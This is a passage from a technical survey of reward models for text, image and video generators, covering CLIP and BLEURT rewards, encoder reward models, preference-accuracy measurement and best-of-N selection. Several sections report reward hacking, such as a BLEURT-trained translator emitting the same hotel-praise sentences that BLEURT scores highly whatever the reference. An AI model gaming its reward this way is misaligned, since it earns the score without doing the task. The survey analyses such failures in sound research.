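CLIP can also reward text if the developer holds the image fixed and varies the caption. *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* (Cho, Yoon and colleagues, 2022) used this approach. Captioning models that imitate human captions tend to mention only the most obvious objects. But because CLIP is trained to match images with their captions, its score favours details that set one image apart from others.

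CLIP is not very sensitive to word order, so a generator trained on the plain CLIP score produced ungrammatical captions that repeated words. The researchers made damaged copies of human captions by repeating, inserting, removing, swapping and shuffling words, then fine-tuned CLIP's text encoder, with a small extra head, to tell the originals from the copies. Adding the head's output to the reward reduced these errors and required no new human labels. Human judges preferred the resulting captions to those from a model trained on CIDEr, a standard measure of word overlap with human captions.

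### Translation metrics and "universal" translations

Machine translation researchers have fine-tuned encoders on human ratings for years. BLEURT starts from BERT and compares a translation with a human reference. COMET starts from XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual encoder, and also uses the source sentence. Both correlate with human ratings better than BLEU does, which makes them attractive as training rewards.

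Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, tested what happens when a translation system trains on such metrics. They first trained ordinary translation models, then continued with minimum risk training, which minimizes the expected loss over a set of candidate translations:

$$\mathcal{R}(\theta) = \sum_{\hat y} P(\hat y \mid x;\, \theta)\,\Delta(\hat y, y)$$

Here $x$ is the source sentence, $y$ is the reference, and $\Delta$ is low when the candidate $\hat y$ has a high metric score. Training therefore shifts probability toward candidates with high scores. The table shows how much scores on several metrics changed for English-to-German translation when training used one of those metrics. A fall of more than 100% means the score became negative. UniTE is another metric built on XLM-RoBERTa.

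| Metric used as the reward | BLEU | BERTScore | BLEURT | COMET | UniTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | +0.7% | +0.7% | +0.7% | +4.6% | +4.3% |
| BLEURT | −100% | −107% | +15% | −435% | −423% |
| COMET | −15% | −3% | +2% | +13% | +11% |

For many inputs, the system trained on BLEURT stopped translating and produced the same clumsy German sentences praising a hotel's location and helpful staff. Two nearly identical versions made up 1,075 of the 3,003 test outputs. Yan and colleagues called these "universal" translations because BLEURT rated them highly whatever the reference was. One scored 0.87 against the reference "123" and 0.90 against the single letter "a".

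Yan and colleagues trace the problem to two causes. The translation data contained many hotel reviews, so the system could easily produce sentences like these. BLEURT's own training data also came partly from translation corpora, which may explain why it did not penalize them. The language direction also mattered. Training on BLEURT went badly for translation out of English, but the other metrics stayed fairly stable for translation into English.

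Two changes prevented the collapse. The first was to keep some of the ordinary translation loss, which rewards the exact words of the reference:

$$L = \lambda L_{\text{MRT}} + (1-\lambda) L_{\text{NLL}}$$

Here $L_{\text{MRT}}$ is the minimum-risk loss and $L_{\text{NLL}}$ is the ordinary negative log-likelihood loss. Results were best with $\lambda$ at 0.4 or 0.6. The second change was to combine BLEURT with BERTScore or COMET, so that a sentence had to score well on both metrics.

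The outputs' entropy, a measure of how varied they are, was 6.58 bits with BLEURT alone, equivalent to about 96 equally common sentences. With either combination it was 11.55 bits, the maximum for 3,003 outputs, so almost every translation was different.

COMET held up much better as the only reward. The 15% fall in BLEU may partly reflect good translations that use different words from the reference. The rise in UniTE is only weak evidence that translations improved, though, because both metrics start from the same encoder and may share flaws that comparing them can't reveal. Earlier work cited in the paper found that COMET is insensitive to numbers and names.

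### Rewards for open-ended answers

Li and colleagues built PrefBERT to replace BERTScore as a reward for long answers. It is a ModernBERT with 150 million parameters that takes a reference and a generated answer as one input. A reward head turns the summary vector $h$ into a score between 0 and 1:

$$\hat r = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

The training data is about 19,000 answers rated from 1 to 5. A rating of $s$ becomes a target of $(s-1)/4$, and the loss is the squared difference between $\hat r$ and the target. The team then trained two generators with GRPO, and the table gives their average ratings from GPT-4. GRM is a reward model built from a language model with 3 billion parameters, 20 times the size of PrefBERT.

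| Reward in GRPO | 1.5-billion-parameter generator | 3-billion-parameter generator |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.21 | 3.59 |
| ROUGE-L (word overlap) | 2.62 | 3.37 |
| BERTScore | 2.47 | 3.49 |
| PrefBERT | 3.74 | 3.98 |
| GRM | 3.79 | 3.99 |

Fine-tuning an encoder on ratings made it useful where plain similarity had failed. PrefBERT roughly matched GRM and may be better, since GRM led to longer answers and GPT-4 tends to overrate length. But unlike GRM, PrefBERT needs a reference for every prompt.

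RoBERTa-Large can be trained to score answers without a reference answer. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) trained one version on ratings and another on choices between two answers. GPT-3.5-Turbo provided both kinds of label. They used each version to pick the best of 64 answers from Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot. GPT-3.5-Turbo then judged the selected answers against those of an older OpenAI model, either by choosing between the two or by rating each separately. The table shows how often Alpaca's answer won, with ties counting as half a win.

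| Selection method | Judge chooses | Judge rates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | 41.9% |
| RoBERTa trained on choices | 47.3% | 42.0% |
| RoBERTa trained on ratings | 43.9% | 47.7% |

Selection worked best when the judge gave the same kind of feedback that the reward model had learned from. The reward model trained on choices between responses brought no gain when the judge rated each response separately. GPT-3.5-Turbo supplied both the training labels and the final judgments, so the experiment shows that a small encoder can learn that model's preferences. It is weaker evidence that the encoder can learn human preferences, because the paper's human evaluation covered only larger reward models built from Alpaca.

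OpenAssistant, a volunteer project to build an open chatbot, released a reward model based on DeBERTa with about 435 million parameters. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) compared it with nine other models on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human choices between chatbot answers. The OpenAssistant model predicted 72% of the choices, ahead of a 7-billion-parameter reward model at 70%. The comparison was uneven because several of the other models were not designed to rank answers, and OpenAssistant had already trained its model on HH-RLHF.

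Oprea and Bâra then gave the reward head four extra inputs: the answer's length, its toxicity score, whether it was a refusal, and its similarity to the prompt. Together they raised accuracy to 83%. The toxicity score alone raised it to 78%, which supports using a toxicity classifier as one part of a reward. The three-point gain from length is harder to explain, because preferred answers were on average only 16 characters longer than rejected ones, out of about 950. Gains this large from such simple features need confirmation on other data.

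PairRM also starts from DeBERTa, but it takes the prompt and two answers together and predicts which answer is better. It comes from *LLM-Blender* (Jiang, Ren and Lin, 2023), a system that ranks the answers of several language models and merges the best ones. Because both answers are in the same input, the encoder can compare a claim in one with the matching claim in the other. But PairRM judges an answer only relative to another, so a developer who wants a single score for each answer has to combine the results of several comparisons.

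### TinyRM

In *Tiny Reward Models*, Pan (2025) tested this approach with a newer encoder, ModernBERT. The resulting reward models, called TinyRM, have 150 or 400 million parameters. ModernBERT accepts up to 8,192 tokens, compared with BERT's 512, and was trained on 2 trillion tokens of English text, according to *A Diversity Diet for a Healthier Model* (2026).

#### Three training formats

Pan first tried the usual method, which adds a classification head to a summary vector or to the average of all the token vectors. The second format labelled every token according to whether it came from a preferred or a rejected answer, to give the model more feedback per example. Both worked poorly. The third turned the comparison into a fill-in-the-blank question and did much better. Here is a prompt in that format, with a made-up arithmetic problem:

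> Which response is more correct?
>
> Choice 0: 17 × 6 = 102
>
> Choice 1: 17 × 6 = 112
>
> The better option is choice ____

In the real input, a separator token stands between the choices and a mask token marks the blank. The model estimates the probability of each possible token there, and the choice is whichever of "0" and "1" is more probable. With $x$ for the instruction, $y_w$ and $y_l$ for the preferred and rejected answers, and $m$ for the correct token, the training loss is

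$$L = -\log P(m \mid x, y_w, y_l)$$

The format probably works well because it closely resembles ModernBERT's pretraining, which also consisted of filling in hidden tokens. The model can reuse its existing output layer, whereas a classification head starts from random weights and must be trained entirely on the preference data. Pan also cites earlier evidence that training on written instructions improves encoders. The paper gives no scores for the two weaker formats, so the size of the advantage is unknown. It also doesn't separate the effect of the format from the effect of having both answers in one input.

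#### Specialists and their training

Pan trained separate specialists for chat, reasoning and safety. The chat data included 161,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, while the reasoning data had only 54,600 pairs. Each specialist trained on its data once. An automated search selected the learning rate, the wording of the instruction and the number of lower layers to freeze. For the large model, it selected 26 frozen layers for chat, 12 for reasoning and 7 for safety.

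The reasoning specialists did best with DoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and learns a compact correction to them, adjusting size and direction separately. Pan thinks this suggests that the encoder already had some of the needed ability and light training was enough to bring it out. That is plausible, but the paper doesn't test each training choice separately.

#### Results on RewardBench

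The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, a set of prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. The overall score is the average of the three category scores.

| Model | Parameters | Chat | Reasoning | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyRM, three large specialists | 400 million each | 78.8 | 91.2 | 89.3 | 86.4 |
| TinyRM, three small specialists | 150 million each | 73.5 | 83.3 | 78.4 | 78.4 |
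| TinyRM, one combined model | 400 million | 71.0 | 76.7 | 79.2 | 75.6 |
| OpenAssistant's DeBERTa | 400 million | 82.8 | 38.5 | 73.4 | 64.9 |
| Llama3-SteerLM-RM | 70 billion | 89.7 | 90.6 | 92.8 | 91.0 |

The large TinyRM reasoning specialist slightly outscored a 70-billion-parameter reward model, which is 175 times its size. However, TinyRM received both answers at once, while the official RewardBench procedure scores each answer separately, so the two results are not directly comparable. Pan acknowledges this and argues that developers can also present both answers together in real applications.

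The score of 86.4 also depends on the prompts already being sorted into chat, reasoning and safety. For a general-purpose reward model, the fairer figure is the combined model's 75.6, which is lower than the score of the three small specialists. Averaging the specialists' weights didn't produce a good generalist either. The large specialists scored lowest on chat. Pan suggests that large language models have an advantage in chat because they have already trained on conversations. Training the chat specialist on some conversations raised its score from 78.8 to 83.9.

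OpenAssistant's model scored well below 50% on reasoning, which is worse than guessing. It may have given higher scores to a style of writing that happened to be more common in the wrong answers.

#### The cost of comparing answers in pairs

Comparing answers in pairs reduces the computational advantage of a small model. A reward model that scores answers separately needs 64 runs for 64 answers. Comparing every pair once takes $64 \times 63 / 2 = 2{,}016$ runs, and each run includes two answers, so the model processes 63 times as much answer text. That cancels most of the advantage of being 175 times smaller. A knockout tournament picks a winner in only 63 comparisons, which is enough for best-of-N, but it doesn't give every answer a score, which GRPO requires.

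### Why most text reward models start from decoders

Most recent text reward models start from a decoder, a language model that generates text from left to right. In the standard method, described in *SparseRM* (2025), developers replace the next-token prediction layer with a linear layer that outputs one score, then train with the pairwise loss.

One reason is that a company training a chatbot already has a large decoder that knows many facts and can follow instructions, and it can turn a copy of that decoder into a reward model. BERT-style encoders are much smaller and have had little training on conversations. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a technical report on a large language model, describes a reward model that starts from the company's own fine-tuned language model and compares each answer with a fixed reference answer. The reward model also reasons in writing before giving its confidence,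 which a BERT-style encoder isn't built to do.

Decoders probably lead in reward modelling mostly because of their size and training, since their left-to-right design doesn't seem to help with scoring. *NeoMME* (2026) cites a comparison called Ettin, which trained encoders and decoders of the same shape on the same data. The encoders did better at classification and retrieval, and the decoders did better at generation. Choosing the better answer is closer to classification than to generation.

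A 2026 reward model tries to combine the strengths of both. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *BiArbiter*, started from a 4-billion-parameter decoder. In a decoder, each token's vector can draw only on earlier tokens. If the question to be judged comes at the end of the input, it can't affect the vectors of the answer before it. Peng and colleagues removed this restriction in the eight layers that use full attention. They then computed the score from the final vector $h$:

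$$z = \frac{h \cdot w_A - h \cdot w_B}{0.75}$$

The vectors $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the decoder's existing output weights for the letters A and B, which stand for "satisfies" and "does not satisfy". As in TinyRM, the score comes from the pretrained model's token prediction, so there is no new head to train.

BiArbiter reached 89.1% on RewardBench, and removing the restriction improved accuracy both before and after fine-tuning. It scored a 1,024-token input in 0.13 seconds, 40 to 80 times faster than having the same decoder write out its reasoning first. A developer can therefore get much of an encoder's speed and keep a decoder's pretraining, which weakens the case for starting from a BERT-style model.

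Even research on small reward models now often uses decoders. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026), for example, trains a 7-billion-parameter generator with rewards from decoders of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Those decoders are small by current standards but 4 to 10 times the size of the larger TinyRM.

### Where small encoders are still useful

Encoders remain a good choice for narrow judgments that a system makes very often. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 210-million-parameter encoder to decide whether an answer matches a known correct one. Simple rules often fail at this because the same answer can be written in many ways, such as "2.00" and "2$". They trained the encoder on about a million examples labelled by a large language model, whose labels agreed with human ones 97.5% of the time.

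The table gives the average accuracy over the paper's 15 tasks, which cover multiple-choice questions, questions about a passage and mathematics.

| Method | Parameters | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | none | 82.8% |
| Qwen-3, fine-tuned on the same data | 600 million | 91.2% |
| Qwen-3, not fine-tuned | 14 billion | 93.3% |
| BERT-as-a-Judge | 210 million | 94.2% |

The comparison with the larger Qwen-3 model is biased toward the encoder, which was trained on labels from the same source as the test labels. The smaller Qwen-3 model is a fairer comparison because it had the same training data as the encoder and a similar training budget. The encoder beat the smaller model on 12 of the 15 tasks with about a third of the parameters.

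Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues designed the encoder to evaluate models and did not use it as a training reward, but it could plausibly serve as one for questions with known answers. *Step 3.5 Flash* already uses model-based checkers when training on science and mathematics questions, and they gave results 2 points better on average than a rule-based checker. A developer would still need to look for equivalents of BLEURT's hotel sentences, since accuracy on ordinary answers is weak evidence of accuracy on the unusual ones that training can produce.

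The savings grow with the number of answers. In Li and colleagues' experiment, one pass through 29,536 prompts with four answers each required about 118,000 scores, which PrefBERT could produce using a twentieth as many parameters as GRM. An encoder is also small enough to run without a graphics card. BERT-as-a-Judge, for example, takes about 0.2 seconds per answer on a laptop processor.

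## Measuring whether a reward model agrees with people

Researchers usually test a reward model by measuring its preference accuracy. They show people two outputs for the same prompt, record which one each person prefers, and check whether the reward model gives that output the higher score. The result depends on how the researchers count ties, and it means little unless we know how often people agree with one another.

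### Counting ties

People sometimes like two images equally, but a model's scores for them are almost never equal. Kirstain and colleagues therefore converted PickScore's scores into win probabilities and predicted a tie whenever the two probabilities differed by less than a threshold $t$. In the earlier example, the probabilities were 0.73 and 0.27. Their gap of 0.46 would be a tie if $t$ were 0.5, but a win for the first image if $t$ were 0.3. For each model they compared, they chose the threshold that worked best on a separate validation set.

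A prediction earns one point if it matches the person's label, half a point if exactly one of the two is a tie, and nothing otherwise. Suppose a model gets six pairs out of ten right, two half right and two wrong:

$$\frac{6 \times 1 + 2 \times 0.5 + 2 \times 0}{10} = 70\%$$

The same answers would score 60% if the half-right pairs counted as wrong, and 75% (six out of eight) if the researchers dropped them. Researchers use all of these conventions. For example, *MJ-Video* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports both a strict accuracy and one with half points.

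The way ties are counted can change which reward model scores higher. *MJ-Bench* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2024) tested reward models on pairs of images in which one matches the prompt better. When predicted ties counted as wrong, PickScore beat HPS v2.1 by 58.8% to 47.3%. When they were excluded, HPS v2.1 beat PickScore by 70.1% to 64.6%. HPS v2.1 often gave the two images nearly equal scores, but when it did separate them, it was right more often than PickScore.

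Ties also raise the score a useless model can get. Under the half-point rule, a model that predicts a tie for every pair gets a full point for each real tie and half a point for every other pair. If 68 of Pick-a-Pic's 500 test pairs were ties, this model would score exactly 56.8%, which is the score Kirstain and colleagues report for both random guessing and the aesthetic predictor. The threshold search probably led both to predict ties throughout.

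### The human ceiling

Nobody can predict every choice, because people disagree. Suppose a share $p$ of people prefer image A to image B. Two people chosen at random agree with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

If a fraction $p$ of people prefer one image in a pair, a model that always picks the more popular image agrees with a random person with probability $\max(p, 1-p)$. With $p = 0.8$, the model agrees with a random person 80% of the time, while two random people agree with each other 68% of the time. A reward model can therefore agree with people more often than they agree with each other just by learning the majority's taste. It can't exceed 80% on such pairs unless it knows something about the person choosing.

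Wu and colleagues measured human agreement on the HPD v2 test set in two ways. One person agreed with another on 78.1% of image pairs, and with the average ranking of several people on 85.0%. HPS v2 scored 83.3%. The slightly higher 85.0% seems to be the fairer comparison, because HPS v2's accuracies on individual pairs of generators are consistent with a test that used one combined label for each pair of images.

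Xu and colleagues found that two annotators agreed 65.3% of the time on ImageReward's data, while two of the researchers did so 71.2% of the time. ImageReward's accuracy is 65.1%, about what one annotator would achieve. The test set's labels may be a little more reliable than the rest, because the labels for its 466 prompts came from annotators who agreed more with the researchers.

#### Does PickScore beat people?

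Kirstain and colleagues describe PickScore as superhuman because it predicted 70.5% of users' choices, while human experts predicted 68.0%. The experts were friends and colleagues of the team, and they had to rely on the prompt alone to guess what the user wanted. Kirstain and colleagues acknowledge this, so the claim is only that PickScore predicts a user's choice better than a person who doesn't know the user.

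Even that claim is uncertain. With 500 test examples, an accuracy near 70% has a sampling error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{500}} \approx 0.02$$

or about two points. The lead of 2.5 points amounts to 12 or 13 examples. The paper does give a spread of ±0.142 for PickScore, but this comes from training the model with three random seeds and testing each version on the same examples. It leaves out the possibility that another 500 examples would have given a different result. The tie threshold also favoured the model. The researchers tuned it to the scoring rule, whereas the experts simply declared a tie when they saw one.

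#### Differences between individual users

Some of the disagreement between people is stable personal taste, which a model can learn. Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalize at Test Time*, studied 631 Pick-a-Pic users. They put small trained heads on a frozen SigLIP encoder, which resembles CLIP, to give each image 50 scores $s(x, c)$. The reward for user $u$ is a weighted sum of those scores:

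$$r_u(x, c) = \lambda_u \cdot s(x, c)$$

The weights $\lambda_u$ come from that user's past choices, through the usual pairwise loss. Accuracy on 50 held-out pairs per user was about 77% with personal weights and about 70% with weights shared by all users. The gain was between 5.5 and 7.9 points for both short and long user histories.

The true gain may be smaller. Pick-a-Pic's app keeps the winning image on screen for the next comparison, so consecutive pairs share an image. If the researchers split each user's pairs at random, some test images also appeared in training. Still, a gain of this size suggests a single score for everyone misses individual preferences that a model could predict.

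### Accuracy on other people's data

The 2023 reward models had an advantage on their own test sets. The next table shows how each model performed on the others' test sets. HPS is the predecessor of HPS v2.

| Reward model | Pick-a-Pic | ImageReward | HPD v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-H, not fine-tuned | 60.8% | 57.1% | 65.1% |
| ImageReward | 61.1% | 65.1% | 74.0% |
| HPS | 66.7% | 61.2% | 77.6% |
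| PickScore | 70.5% | 62.9% | 79.8% |
| HPS v2 | not tested | 65.7% | 83.3% |

ImageReward transferred badly to Pick-a-Pic, where it barely beat plain CLIP. PickScore kept more of its advantage, perhaps because it had over four times as much training data and a wider range of users. On ImageReward's own test set, HPS v2 and ImageReward differed by 0.6 points, which is within the sampling error.

Wu and colleagues also tested HPS v2 on images from five generators absent from its training data. They published its accuracy and the rate at which people agreed for each pair of generators. The figures below are averages of those results, excluding real photographs.

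| Generators compared | Human agreement | HPS v2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both in the training data | 65.1% | 74.6% |
| One in the training data | 84.9% | 89.5% |
| Neither in the training data | 71.6% | 75.1% |

HPS v2 exceeds human agreement by 9.5 points when it was trained on images from both generators being compared, but by only 3.5 points when it was trained on images from neither. Its raw accuracy is about as high on new generators as on familiar ones, but the new generators differ more in quality, which makes these comparisons easier for people too.

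Much of that drop comes from one generator, VQGAN+CLIP, which adjusts an image over hundreds of steps to raise CLIP's score for how well it matches the prompt. On comparisons that involve VQGAN+CLIP, HPS v2 averaged 71.0%, below the human agreement of 75.1%. On all the others it averaged 86.4%, above the human figure of 78.7%. HPS v2 is a fine-tuned CLIP, so it may overrate images that were optimized for CLIP. The evidence is mixed, though, because FuseDream also optimizes for CLIP and caused no such problem when the other image came from a different generator.

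### Ranking whole generators

Researchers often use a reward model to rank generators by overall quality. They average its scores over many images from each generator and compare the resulting ranking with a human one. Xu and colleagues did this for six generators and also included FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images.

| Generator | People | ImageReward | CLIP | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
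| Openjourney | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| DALL·E 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Versatile Diffusion | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| CogView2 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Spearman's rank correlation summarizes how well two rankings match. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of generator $i$ and there are $n$ generators, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

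For CLIP, the rank differences are 1, 2, 0, 3, 0 and 0, and their squares add up to 14, so $\rho = 1 - 84/210 = 0.60$. ImageReward's ranking matches the human one exactly, so its $\rho$ is 1.00, and FID's is 0.09.

With only six generators, about one random ordering in eight would do at least as well as CLIP did. Only one in 720 would do as well as ImageReward, but its own developers ranked the images. They also compared only the best of each generator's ten images per prompt, while ImageReward's figure is an average over all ten. On captions of photographs, DALL·E 2 moved from third place to first in ImageReward's ranking.

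Kirstain and colleagues ran a larger test, with 14,000 choices by real users between images from 45 versions of four generators. The versions differed in their guidance scale, which controls how strongly the prompt steers the image. The team calculated Elo ratings for the versions, as in chess, first from the users' choices and then from each reward model's predictions. The correlation with the users' ratings was 0.79 for PickScore, 0.67 for HPS, 0.49 for ImageReward and 0.31 for CLIP-H. The test favours PickScore, which was trained on data from the same app. Even so, ImageReward's drop from 1.00 to 0.49 shows how much the correlation depends on the generators and prompts in the comparison.

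A reward model's ranking of generators can correlate highly with people's even if the model makes many mistakes on individual images. ImageReward misjudges about a third of the pairs in its own test set, but scattered mistakes largely cancel out when scores are averaged over 1,000 images per generator. They matter more when a developer uses the score to choose among outputs for one prompt.

### Comparing the images that rewards select

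A selection test directly measures how well a reward model picks images that people prefer. Kirstain and colleagues generated 100 images for each of 100 prompts, used several reward models to select the highest-scoring image for each prompt, and showed people pairs of the selected images. To vary the images, they used 20 prompt templates, some of which added words such as "breathtaking" and "award-winning".

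People preferred PickScore's choice to CLIP-H's 71.3% of the time and to the aesthetic predictor's 85.1% of the time. They also preferred it to an image picked at random from the whole set (82.0%) and to a random image made from the plain prompt (71.4%). With 100 prompts, each figure has a sampling error of about 4 points.

CLIP-H's top-scoring image out of 100 lost to PickScore's about as often as a single random image from the plain prompt did, and the aesthetic predictor's lost more often. This suggests that selecting with the wrong reward can be no better than not selecting at all, though the evidence is indirect because nobody compared CLIP-H's selections with the random images.

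Selection tests are more demanding than accuracy on ordinary pairs because the highest-scoring image out of 100 may rank first due to an error in the reward. They are also expensive, since each new reward model picks different images that people must then judge.

### Current benchmarks

Benchmarks test different reward models on the same pairs. The best known for text is RewardBench, on which TinyRM's combined model scored 75.6%. Results on RewardBench may be a poor guide to performance on harder prompts, because models score about 20 points lower on average on its successor, *RewardBench 2*. The *RewardBench 2* paper also notes that better evaluation has not brought matching gains when developers use reward models in training.

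#### Images

Chen and colleagues built MJ-Bench from pairs of images with a known reason to prefer one. To test image quality, for instance, they blurred a good picture or replaced a hand or face with a distorted one. The table shows accuracy excluding predicted ties.

| Reward model | Match to prompt | Image quality | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 59.5% | 68.4% | 33.3% |
| Aesthetic predictor | 52.7% | 92.5% | 53.6% |
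| ImageReward | 64.7% | 81.8% | 38.7% |
| PickScore | 64.6% | 89.6% | 42.2% |
| HPS v2.1 | 70.1% | 93.5% | 41.3% |
| GPT-4o, a VLM | 62.5% | 98.7% | 100.0% |

The encoder rewards are good at detecting damaged images and are competitive with GPT-4o at judging how well an image matches its prompt. On safety, all of them except the aesthetic predictor chose the unsafe image more often than the safe one, probably because an unsafe image can match an unsafe prompt better. GPT-4o had a perfect safety score, but it judged the two images equal in about 65% of the safety pairs.

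Chen and colleagues then trained copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on feedback from HPS v2.1 and five VLMs, and had people rank the results. The copy trained with HPS v2.1 came first for prompt match and last for safety, which agrees with the table. The NeurIPS version of *MJ-Bench* (Chen, Wen and colleagues, 2025) extended the benchmark to composition and visualization, and again found that small encoder-based scorers beat open VLMs on prompt match and quality but not on safety or bias.

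Newer VLMs do much better than those. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) used images from recent generators such as GPT-Image and Imagen 4. Nine VLMs judged each pair of images, and the team dropped the easy pairs, where at least 90% of the verdicts agreed. Three people then rated each remaining pair, and the team dropped those the raters found unclear. This left 1,000 pairs on which annotators agreed 95.3% of the time.

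| Reward model | Starting model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | CLIP | 51.0% |
| ImageReward | BLIP | 54.0% |
| HPS v2 | CLIP | 54.7% |
| PickScore | CLIP | 58.6% |
| HPSv3 | 7-billion-parameter VLM | 60.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Open VLM, prompted | 64.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Commercial VLM, prompted | 74.4% |

HPS v2 scored 83.3% on its own test set but is close to chance here. Hu and colleagues suggest that older reward models do badly because they learned from images by much weaker generators. Removing the easy pairs must also have lowered the scores. Human disagreement can't explain the drop, because the remaining pairs have clear answers. In 57.4% of the pairs, both images come from the same generator, which makes them harder to judge. Gemini 3 Pro got 70.4% of these right, compared with 79.7% when the generators differed. The lower figure is particularly relevant to developers,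 since a reward model used to improve a generator has to compare that generator's own outputs.

VLMs have continued to improve. In May 2026, the top score on Wizwand's leaderboard *Human Preference Agreement on MM-RewardBench2 T2I* (2026) was 78.9%, for a system built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, while PickScore was still at 58.6%. Small differences on such leaderboards mean little, because reported scores for the same model vary. Wizwand's *Image Generation Assessment on MMRB2 (test)* (2026) lists PickScore at 57.6% and HPSv3 at 58.5%, each at least a point lower than in the table above.

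#### Video

*Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) introduced VideoReward and a benchmark, VideoGen-RewardBench. The benchmark has 26,500 pairs of videos from modern generators, with separate human choices for visual quality, motion quality, prompt match and overall quality. VideoReward matched the human choice on overall quality for 73.6% of pairs, excluding ties. An older model, VideoScore, scored 71.7% on short clips from early generators but only 50.2% on VideoGen-RewardBench, so video reward models go out of date, as image reward models do.

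Ties matter a great deal in this benchmark. On motion quality, random guessing scores 59.1% when ties are included, and so does VideoScore.

The published comparison covers only rewards built from VLMs. It omits CLIP-type rewards averaged over frames, VideoMAE, and V-JEPA, so it can't show how encoder rewards rank on video. The tests on reduced-motion clips and on PhysicsIQ are more informative about encoder rewards, but much narrower.

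### Why agreement doesn't make a reward safe to optimize

All of these tests use outputs from generators that were not optimized against the reward model under test. Optimization shifts outputs toward whatever scores highest, including anything the reward model overrates, so rare errors can become common.

Suppose one image in 1,000 has a flaw that the reward model mistakes for excellence. A test of 500 pairs contains 1,000 images, so the flaw would appear about once and cost at most 0.2 points of accuracy, far too little to notice. But a developer who generates 100 images and keeps the highest-scoring one will pick a flawed image about 10% of the time, because

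$$1 - 0.999^{100} \approx 0.095$$

With 1,000 images the figure is 63%, and training can push the generator to produce the flaw on nearly every prompt.

Benchmark accuracy helps predict the results of mild selection. Hu and colleagues used seven VLM judges to choose the best of eight outputs, and the more accurate judges produced larger gains, with correlations above 0.8. They didn't include encoder rewards in this experiment, and choosing among eight ordinary outputs optimizes the reward far less strongly than training does.

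VideoReward had the highest accuracy on VideoGen-RewardBench, yet Liu and colleagues warn that it can keep giving high scores while people see a marked fall in video quality. They blame the reward's differentiability, which lets a generator follow its gradient toward errors. That can't be the whole explanation, since BLEURT's "universal" translations emerged from training that used only the metric's scores, not its gradients. Developers need people to judge the outputs again after optimization to find such failures.

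## Using the reward to improve a generator

Developers can use a reward to pick or steer outputs without changing the generator's weights, or they can train the generator to produce outputs with higher rewards. The methods differ in how much information they need from the reward.

| Method | What the reward must supply | Changes the generator's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | A ranking of outputs | No |
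| DPO on pairs labelled by the reward | A ranking of outputs | Yes |
| Policy gradient | A number for each output | Yes |
| Training with reward gradients | A derivative | Yes |
| Guidance during sampling | A derivative | No |

An encoder reward for images or video can support all five methods because its score is differentiable with respect to the pixels.

### Best-of-N

Best-of-N only picks the highest-scoring of N finished outputs, so it doesn't require access to the generator's weights. Yuan and colleagues could therefore apply it to Sora 2, which they could use only through an online interface.

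Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the generator produces output $x$, and let $F(r(x))$ be the share of its outputs for the same prompt that score lower. For $x$ to win, the other $N-1$ outputs must all score lower, which has probability $F(r(x))^{N-1}$. Any of the N outputs could be the winner, so, leaving ties aside, best-of-N samples from

$$p_N(x) = N\,p(x)\,[F(r(x))]^{N-1}$$

With $N = 16$, an output at the 99th percentile of reward becomes about 14 times as likely as before, and an output at the median becomes about 2,000 times less likely.

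The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far this distribution is from the original one. It is the average of $\log(p_N/p)$ over the outputs that best-of-N keeps. If $u = F(r(x))$, then $u$ has density $N u^{N-1}$ for the kept output, and the average of $\log u$ is $-1/N$. Therefore

$$\text{KL} = \log N + (N-1)\left(-\frac{1}{N}\right) = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

This grows slowly with $N$, from 1.84 nats at $N = 16$ to 3.17 at $N = 64$ and 5.91 at $N = 1{,}000$. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.) The values are the same for every reward without ties. No output can become more than $N$ times as likely, so best-of-$N$ helps little on prompts for which the generator almost never produces a good answer.

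People notice the improvement when the reward is suitable. Xu and colleagues used ImageReward and other scorers to select the top three of 9, 25 or 64 images, and annotators then ranked the selections. On average, ImageReward's selections beat random ones 77.1% of the time, compared with 69.3% for CLIP's and 69.8% for the aesthetic predictor's.

Most of the gain can come from the first few candidates. When Yuan and colleagues selected videos from the generator vLDM with V-JEPA 2, the PhysicsIQ score rose from 27.76 without selection to 31.87 with four candidates and 32.90 with sixteen. (The paper also gives 27.76 for two candidates, exactly the score without selection, which looks like a labelling error.)

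The drawback is that each finished output takes N times as much computation. MAGI-1 takes 266 seconds to make one video on eight H200 GPUs, so making sixteen candidates in sequence takes 71 minutes. Dropping weak candidates before they are complete could save time. Yuan and colleagues tried two methods that use the reward partway through generation, but these reached only 29.24 and 28.87 with a budget of 16. Early estimates of a video are probably too blurry to score reliably.

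### Preference pairs labelled by the reward

Direct preference optimization (DPO) can train the generator with the same kind of information. The developer generates several outputs for each prompt and uses the reward to choose a winner $y^+$ and a loser $y^-$. As the survey by Li and colleagues gives it, the loss is

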